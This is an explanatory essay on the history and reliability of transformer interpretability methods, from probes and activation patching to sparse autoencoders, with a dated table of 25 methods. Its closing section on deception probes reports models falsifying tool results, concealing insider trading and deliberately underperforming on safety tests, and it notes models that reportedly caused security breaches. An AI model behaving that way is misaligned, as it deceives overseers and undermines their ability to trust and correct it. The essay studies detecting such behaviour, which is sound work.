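# The recent history of transformer interpretability, and how far to trust methods this young

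## What it means to interpret a transformer

Transformer interpretability is the study of what happens inside a language model between its input and its output. The transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants. It turns text into numbers and runs them through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on large amounts of text. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose how the trained network will process a word such as "Colosseum", and they cannot simply look it up afterwards. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to work out what they represent and how they lead to an answer.

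Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. Strictly, the term means explaining a model's behaviour by its internal causes, but researchers use it loosely. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any work that describes a model's internals, and reports that researchers are confused about what makes a study "mechanistic".

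### One prompt from start to finish

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for running interpretability experiments, reports that one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers that stands for that token. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

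From then on every token position has its own running list, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this list but adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, as most accounts do.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

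The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and from every earlier one. The comparison gives each of those positions a share proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of entries in each vector. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the "values", according to these shares, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. In the example, the last token is "of", which on its own has nothing to do with Italy, so whatever the model has computed about the Colosseum must reach that position through attention heads.

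The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. A common choice of function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the heads route information and the MLP layers transform it, which includes much of the recall of facts.

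After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "Rome" has the highest probability, the model is likely to output it. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the prompt and runs again.

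### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who downloads an open model has all of these matrices and can reproduce every number in the process, including the output, without knowing why the model produces that output. Elhage and colleagues compare explaining the output to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the machine code is complete but a person needs something closer to the source code to understand the program.

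Transformers are hard to interpret partly because of their size. Even GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. But small models are hard to interpret too, because the individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. If one rotates the stream, and makes a matching rotation of every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, the entries change but the model behaves exactly as before. A researcher therefore first has to find which directions in the stream matter.

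In one case, a person can understand the model by reading its weights. With all the layers removed, the model only uses one matrix to turn a token into a vector and another to turn the vector into logits. The product of the two matrices is a table of which token tends to follow which. "Obama" scores high after "Barack", for example, which a person can check against ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues extended this kind of reading to models with one or two layers of attention and no MLPs, but they reported much less success with MLP layers, which every full-sized language model has.

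### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. For the token "dog", Rai and colleagues suggest the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They measure that strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The idea that features are directions is an assumption, and it has known exceptions.

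The field also has no single definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that a feature's activation both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. A claim to have found a feature can therefore be stronger in one paper than in another.

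In language models, few individual neurons seem to respond to only one recognisable thing, although neurons are the obvious place to look for features. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Three features in a plane show how this could work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network has to store three features there, A ("is in Italy"), B ("is written in French") and C ("mentions a dog"), and gives them vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. Each pair then has a dot product of −0.5. If A alone is present at strength 1, the activation is A's own vector, and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readouts are interference, caused by the overlap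 between the vectors. ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that recovery is exact whenever only one feature is active, at any strength. The following table adds the other cases.

| Features present | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
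| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can tell from the activation whether the input has all three features or none. Superposition is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

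The same picture shows how neurons can be polysemantic. If the two axes of the plane are neurons and A lies along the first axis, then features A, B and C have coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three features, and the second's changes with both B and C. Neither neuron represents a single feature, although each of the three directions does.

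Larger spaces have room for more features than a plane, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and any two of them can interfere only slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn such layouts. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without any overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neuron axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, though their directions stay perpendicular. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such neurons.

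### Present, used, explained

An interpretability paper may claim that some information is present in an activation, that the model uses this information, or that the researchers have found the full mechanism behind a behaviour. These claims need quite different evidence, but researchers, and journalists even more, easily conflate them. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels rather than the three used here, but their scale runs in the same direction.

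Information is **present** in an activation if it can be read out more accurately than one could guess without the activation. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues that uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower" in layer 20.

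So some information about France is present by layer 20, but it may not affect the answer, since later layers may overwrite it or never use it. Failing to read a feature is also weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two features share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear readout never captures more than half of either feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare. A researcher using only a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hardly stored them.

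To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. The simplest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. But ablation can remove several pieces of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations for a prompt about the Colosseum carry several facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component may spoil the answer because the model lost any of these facts.

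Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another, using two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

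When Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on the Colosseum prompt, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A shift towards "Paris" means that the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and that later layers used it. A single patch like this is only a start, and a research experiment sweeps over layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

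Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so the effect needs a score. A common one uses the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it as follows:

score = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel − Colosseum)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the Eiffel Tower behaviour. Suppose the difference is +4 in the Eiffel run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 after the patch. The score is then (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Logit differences work better here than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

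The score can also mislead, because a patch that merely damaged the model, so that it no longer preferred either city, would bring the difference to 0 and earn a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well. The results also depend on the choice of the second prompt. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that deal with language. A component that treats the original and altered prompts alike will not show up. Zhang and Nanda altered the same sentences in two ways, by substituting another name and by adding random noise to the name's vector, and the two methods identified different sets of attention heads as important.

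A claim to have explained a behavior by finding its mechanism usually describes a circuit, a set of model components and connections said to carry out one task. A successful patch falls well short of this. The state at layer 20 already contains the results of all the earlier layers, so patching it doesn't show how the model got from "Eiffel Tower" to France, or what the later layers did next.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between sufficient and necessary parts with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination. Patching from the intact prompt into a scrambled one tests which parts are sufficient to restore the answer, and it finds only the neuron. Patching from the scrambled prompt into the intact one tests which parts are necessary, and it finds the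 head, the neuron and both words. This second test can understate a head's importance, because in some models other heads take over part of its work when researchers disable it (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite).

The standard way to check a proposed circuit is to disrupt everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Success is a matter of degree, and a circuit that keeps 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is arguably better than one that keeps 90% with 10%. Even a good result shows only that the listed parts suffice on the prompts tested, and the description of what each part does could still be wrong. At the most demanding level in the scheme of Shi and colleagues, an explanation must therefore predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. For the Colosseum prompt, that would mean naming the heads that bring the landmark's location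 to the final "of", saying what they carry, and correctly predicting the model's answer when one of them is altered.

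## How old the methods are, and why so many are new

By December 2026, most methods for interpreting transformers were at least two years old, though at the end of 2024 it was about right to say that most were younger. Of 25 methods from the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, only five had been used on language models for less than two years, and most of the underlying ideas are at least as old as the transformer. The field still looks new to many people who enter it, partly because it has grown so fast and partly because popular guides often start their history in 2021 or 2022.

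### Twenty-five methods and their dates

Barez and colleagues usually cite a paper by its year of formal publication, which can be long after researchers started using the method. They date the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to 2025, but the preprint came out in March 2023. The table therefore dates each method by the first public preprint or blog post with results on a transformer language model, including models such as BERT that fill gaps in a text.

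Variants of a method share a row. The sample leaves out general statistical techniques such as principal component analysis. It also leaves out training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to training examples and which Barez and colleagues do not treat as mechanistic analysis. The third column gives the date of an early recognisable version of the method's central idea in another setting. Choosing these dates takes some judgement, and a historian could move several of them by years.

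| Method | First use on a transformer language model | Earlier form of the idea | Age in December 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Aug 2018 | 2015, word vectors | 8.3 |
| Attention maps: pictures of where heads attend | Apr 2019 | 2014, recurrent translation models | 7.7 |
| Activation patching | Apr 2020 | 2001, causal mediation analysis | 6.7 |
| Amnesic probing: erasing what a probe finds | Jun 2020 | 2018, recurrent networks | 6.5 |
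| Logit lens | Aug 2020 | 2016, classifiers on middle layers of image networks | 6.3 |
| Circuit analysis by hand | Dec 2021 | 2020, image networks | 5.0 |
| ROME: locating and rewriting a stored fact | Feb 2022 | 2020, image generators | 4.8 |
| Steering vectors: directions added to change behaviour | May 2022 | 2013, arithmetic with word vectors | 4.6 |
| Softmax linear units: neurons that compete to be active | Jun 2022 | 1985, competitive learning | 4.5 |
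| Distributed alignment search: matching directions to named variables | Mar 2023 | 2019, causal abstraction | 3.8 |
| Tuned lens | Mar 2023 | 2016, as for the logit lens | 3.8 |
| Automatic circuit discovery: pruning connections a task does not need | Apr 2023 | 1988, pruning of small networks | 3.7 |
| Model-written descriptions of neurons or features | May 2023 | 2017, automatic labels for neurons in image networks | 3.6 |
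| Sparse autoencoders: rewriting activations with a learned dictionary | Sep 2023 | 1996, sparse coding of images | 3.3 |
| Edge attribution patching: estimating many patches from gradients | Oct 2023 | 2013, gradient maps for image classifiers | 3.2 |
| Patchscopes: a prompt that makes a model describe an activation | Jan 2024 | No clear forerunner | 2.9 |
| Local learning coefficient: a measure of how complex a learned solution is | Feb 2024 | 2001, singular learning theory | 2.8 |
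| Transcoders: sparse imitations of an MLP layer | Jun 2024 | 2006, small models that imitate large ones | 2.5 |
| Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers or models | Oct 2024 | 1996, sparse coding of images | 2.2 |
| LatentQA: a model trained to answer questions about activations | Dec 2024 | 2021, language models that read image vectors | 2.0 |
| Attribution graphs: diagrams of which features influenced which | Mar 2025 | 2015, relevance propagation in image classifiers | 1.8 |
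| Sparse mixtures of linear transforms: splitting an MLP into simple operations | 2025 | 1991, mixtures of experts | Under 2 |
| Weight-sparse training: models with most weights at zero | Nov 2025 | 1988, pruning of small networks | 1.1 |
| Attention-sparse training: heads that attend to few tokens | Dec 2025 | 2016, sparse attention | 1.0 |
| Jacobian lens: reading how an activation will affect later output | 2026 | 2013, gradient maps for image classifiers | Under 1 |

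Five of the 25 methods (20%) are under two years old, counting from their first use on a language model. A count on 1 December 2026 would have given six (24%), because LatentQA's preprint appeared on 11 December 2024. The median age is 3.6 years, and 16 of the 25 (64%) are under four. At the end of 2024, 11 (55%) of the 20 methods that existed were under two years old, so the claim was true then.

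The ideas behind all 25 methods are at least two years old, and 19 of them date from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, or earlier.

Other counting rules raise the share of young methods somewhat. Using the publication years in the survey would add the tuned lens and LatentQA to the young group, for at least seven of 25 (28%). Another rule would count variants as separate methods. Barez and colleagues name at least eight variants published in 2025 or 2026, including two refinements of edge attribution patching and two nonlinear forms of steering, and at least nine older ones, including four redesigns of the sparse autoencoder. Adding these 17 gives 13 young methods out of 42 (31%).

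The date of "first use" is also debatable. The table dates sparse autoencoders from the 2023 preprint that introduced them to most researchers, but another group applied a related form of dictionary learning to BERT in 2021. Attribution graphs in their current form date from March 2025, but circuits made of sparse features appeared a year earlier. A broader definition of first use would leave only four methods under two years old.

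The sample probably understates the number of new methods, though, because the survey covers popular methods up to mid-2026, and a method that came out that spring had little time to become popular. A count of all proposed methods could well give a different result.

### Old ideas on new models

Sparse autoencoders are a good example of a method that is much older than it looks. Neuroscientists had suspected since at least the 1960s that the brain represents what it perceives with few active cells. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of small visual patterns from which they could build any natural image by adding up a few entries. In symbols,

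h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

where h is the image, the columns of D are the patterns and z lists how much of each pattern to use. The patterns they obtained resembled those to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond.

A sparse autoencoder solves the same problem with a language model's activation as h, and its users hope that the columns of D are the model's features. The main technical change is the encoder, a small network that learns to predict z in one step. Classical algorithms search for the best z separately for each h, which is too slow for the number of activations a language model produces. Language researchers already knew of sparse autoencoders before 2023. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, describes sparse encoding as a longstanding interest of language researchers and cites a 2018 paper that trained a sparse autoencoder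 on word vectors.

Guarantees proved for an old method may not hold in a new use. Dictionary learning provably recovers the true dictionary when the dictionary's entries are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate this condition, because their features are correlated. Thirty years of experience with sparse coding are therefore a reason to try the method on a language model, but little evidence that it will find the right dictionary there.

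Other methods depend more on the transformer's architecture. The logit lens, for example, relies on the residual stream that all the layers share, and few earlier networks had anything as convenient to inspect.

The most clearly new idea in the table is using a language model as the interpreter. Model-written descriptions, Patchscopes and LatentQA all need a model that can write a sensible sentence about what it is given, and no such model existed in the 1990s. Researchers using these methods therefore have less earlier work to draw on, including on how to tell when the interpreter's output is made up.

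### From recurrent networks to the Circuits thread

Researchers studied the internals of neural networks long before transformers. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's units could learn to encode interpretable features. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked how the internal state of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence one word at a time. Other groups in the 1990s extracted whole decision procedures from recurrent networks as finite-state machines. Barez and colleagues see this work as a forerunner of today's search for circuits.

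Focused studies of how language networks handle grammar began to appear in 2016, again mostly on recurrent networks. Researchers trained probes to find out whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's part of speech or the length of the sentence. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished until about 2019. The field got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for language processing. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

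A separate line of work began with image classifiers. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. They argued that a classifier's neurons detect recognisable features, such as curves, and that its weights show how simple features combine into complex ones.

Some of these researchers then moved to the new company Anthropic and began studying language models. The earliest article listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* is the mathematical framework by Elhage and colleagues, from December 2021. The group explains there that it built the website because *Distill*, where it would previously have submitted such work, was on hiatus. It then published a paper on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in March 2022, the toy models of superposition in September 2022, and the first large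 study of sparse autoencoders in October 2023.

### Two communities and one word

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits thread, which he led. The thread's first article, published in 2020, describes an attempt to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

Olah later said he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Saliency maps were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision, although confidence in them was falling. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that "machine learning" at the time mostly meant computer vision. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers referred to the main vision conference as to any of the ACL conferences on language. So for image researchers, explaining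 a network by its internal causes was a new programme. Language researchers had relied less on saliency maps and were already using probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons.

When the Circuits researchers switched to language models, they had little contact with the people in the field who had already worked on similar questions for several years. The newcomers often came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many of them worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped that understanding models would help prevent one.

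Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, or met at invitation-only workshops. Some members of their community argued against publishing at all because they feared the results would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

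Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that "mechanistic interpretability" has acquired:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model;
- any research on a model's internals;
- anything the newer community produces;
- all interpretability research on AI, and on language models in particular.

A study that trains a probe and never intervenes on the model is mechanistic in the second sense but not the first. Whether it is mechanistic in the third sense depends on who wrote it. Some researchers have proposed a stricter version of the first sense, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads would not qualify, because it explains only part of that path.

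A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the newer community, shows the confusion. He called activation patching mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but said ROME itself, which uses patching to decide where to edit, was not mechanistic. He also wrote that the mechanistic field "feels distinct", mainly in its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many language researchers have since adopted the label to show they are part of the conversation, and because it tends to attract students and grants.

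### Reinvention, and what the newcomers brought

By 2023 several language researchers were publicly complaining that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a new paper on reading and controlling a model's representations and called it important. But he objected that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and improved baselines.

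Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Arguments about method were also repeated. Between 2018 and 2021, language researchers learned that a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons and that a finding needs an intervention to back it up. A few years later, users of sparse autoencoders had to be told much the same.

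This criticism seems fair, but the evidence is limited. Much of what Saphra and Wiegreffe quote comes from social media posts, and both of them come from the older community, though they are quite generous to the newer one. Earlier work on attention had mostly described heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. The newcomers were particularly interested in polysemantic neurons, which older researchers had noticed but rarely tried to resolve. They also supported their claims about attention patterns with causal tests more often than earlier authors had.

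Some of the separation also had practical causes. For years the ACL restricted when authors could post preprints, which discouraged people used to sharing results immediately. It has since dropped the policy. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the newcomers most of the credit for the field's popularity and for its new energy and money.

The split also helps explain why the methods seem so young. If a newcomer's reading list starts with Anthropic's 2021 papers, then probes, patching and sparse coding all look like inventions of the past few years.

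### Models, people and money

No method in the table can have been used on transformer language models for much more than eight and a half years, because the transformer dates from June 2017. OpenAI's first GPT, one of the earliest of these models, came out in June 2018.

For outside researchers the limit is often tighter, because most methods need a model's weights. OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019 but did not release those of GPT-3, its much larger 2020 successor. Pythia, a family of open models released in April 2023, made it much easier to study how mechanisms form, because it includes 154 saved stages of training for each model. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. Two large public collections of sparse autoencoders cover Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so neither collection could have existed before mid-2024.

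Some methods also needed more computing power than earlier researchers had. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders, the components behind attribution graphs, takes about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022.

The growth in people and papers is harder to measure. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it dramatic but give no headcount. They cite the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which since 2021 has been a main way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, and report that charities linked to effective altruism have granted millions of dollars. Their history also lists eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to Anthropic's October 2023 study of sparse autoencoders. ICML held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and by November 2026 the reference list of the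 survey by Barez and colleagues ran to roughly fifty pages. These are rough indications, but more people working on a topic will usually produce more methods.

Funding is better documented, at least for Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops and sells interpretability tools. It raised a $7 million seed round in August 2024, according to Founder Lodge's *Goodfire*, an entry in a startup database. It raised another $50 million in April 2025, in a round on which the law firm Pillsbury (2025) advised it. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire named Anthropic among the investors and noted that the company was less than a year old.

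Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives its valuation as $1.25 billion. The three funding rounds total $207 million over about eighteen months.

In November 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the talks that summer, while the company was trying to find out how its own models had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the report, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that a senior OpenAI manager suggested a price of more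 than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation, or some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's management thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and served several AI developers, and the two sides did not agree on a sale.

The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Goodfire and three other outside assessors to examine its models from within the company.

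The price is second-hand and there was no deal, so it is better evidence of demand than of what Goodfire is worth, and weaker evidence still of whether the tools work. OpenAI wanted to understand an urgent failure, and it may have been willing to pay for people as much as for methods. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* names one of them, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher whose work particularly interested Altman. Cammarata had co-written the Circuits thread in *Distill*.

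### One tool after another

Researchers also replace their tools quickly. The training of the 2023 sparse autoencoders penalised large values, a known flaw that made features look weaker than they were. Other groups proposed at least four redesigns in 2024, and Barez and colleagues report that the original version now serves mainly as a baseline. Transcoders and crosscoders also appeared in 2024, and the cross-layer transcoders used to build attribution graphs followed in early 2025. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed sparse mixtures of linear transforms, which describe operations, whereas the earlier tools describe features.

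Other families of methods have changed in the same way. The logit lens of 2020 led to the tuned lens in 2023 and the Jacobian lens in 2026. LatentQA appeared eleven months after Patchscopes and already has successors trained on more varied data. This is progress of a sort, since each new version addresses a known fault in an earlier one. But Barez and colleagues warn that researchers propose new kinds of sparse autoencoder faster than anyone can study and replicate the existing ones. An autoencoder that scores better on the usual technical measures, such as how accurately it reconstructs an activation, is also not reliably more useful in practice.

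The tools in the newest papers are therefore generally younger than the 25 methods in the table, and fewer people have tested them. Probes are the main exception. They are the oldest method in the table, have been criticized more than most, and are still among the most widely used.

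## Probes, attention maps and steering vectors, 2016 to 2026

A linear probe is about the simplest tool in the field. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents how polite a text is. They run a few thousand polite and rude texts through it, save one activation x per text from a chosen layer, and fit a logistic regression:

p(polite) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the direction w and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(the probability given to the correct label). In a toy model with two-number activations, training might produce w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A polite text with activation (2, 1) then scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which σ turns into a 0.88 probability of being polite. A rude text with activation (0, 2) scores −3, which becomes a probability of 0.05.

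Researchers test the probe on texts that were not in its training data. Its accuracy depends on where they set the threshold between "polite" and "rude". The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random polite text scores higher than a random rude one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use tools, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

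### The argument over attention maps

Attention maps seemed even easier to use, because the model computes them anyway. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found single heads in BERT that attend from a verb to its direct object, or from a noun to its determiner, although nobody had trained BERT on grammatical labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that other researchers found causal evidence linking attention to syntax at about the same time.

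Clark and colleagues also found many heads that attend mostly to the token separating two sentences, and suggested that such a head does nothing useful on that input. Attention shares alone can mislead because a token's contribution to the head's output also depends on the size of its value vector. A token with a share of 0.9 and a value vector of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a token with a share of 0.1 and a value vector of size 5.

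In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace trained text classifiers with an attention layer and compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly. The two often agreed poorly. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

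Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one example at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, although a network learns both together. They proposed stricter tests, such as training a second model to give the same predictions with different attention. They also argued that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or the only true one. On some datasets, though, a model with uniform attention did about as well as the original, so the attention map can't explain much there.

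Both papers used recurrent networks, so neither settles the question for transformers. Attention maps are a reasonable source of hypotheses, and researchers who want to claim more now usually also run an intervention.

### Did the model know it, and did it use it?

Probes had a similar problem. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A flexible probe with enough labelled data can learn a task by itself, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the model.

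Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The model cannot have learned these tags. A probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag, and the difference between the two tasks is the useful number:

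selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 65% on the random tags, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 96% and 90%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 30 and 6 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo, a recurrent language model. They also found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy and its second layer better selectivity, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

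A selective probe still only shows that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced *Amnesic Probing* (2021) to test whether the model uses it. They train a linear probe and then remove its direction from every activation:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

In the toy example, (2, 1) and (0, 2) both become (0.8, 1.6), so no probe can tell them apart. In a real model, other directions usually still carry some of the information. The researchers therefore train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing. They let the model continue from the edited activations and compare its predictions with the original ones. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

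How accurately a probe could detect a property in BERT was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that property. The method used to measure this reliance erases only the information a linear probe can find and, like any ablation, may also remove other information.

### Probes for deception

AI safety researchers mostly want to use probes as alarms. For that purpose, whether the model or the probe computes the answer matters less than whether the probe still works on inputs unlike its training data. Recent results on this are mixed.

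The best-known example comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Its training data are simple, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then fed in the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true.

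This transferred surprisingly well to other kinds of deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the reported AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

Part of the result did not replicate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all replies. Setting the threshold on whole replies lowered detection on a roleplaying test set from 96% to 73.2% at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate. The mistake could not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

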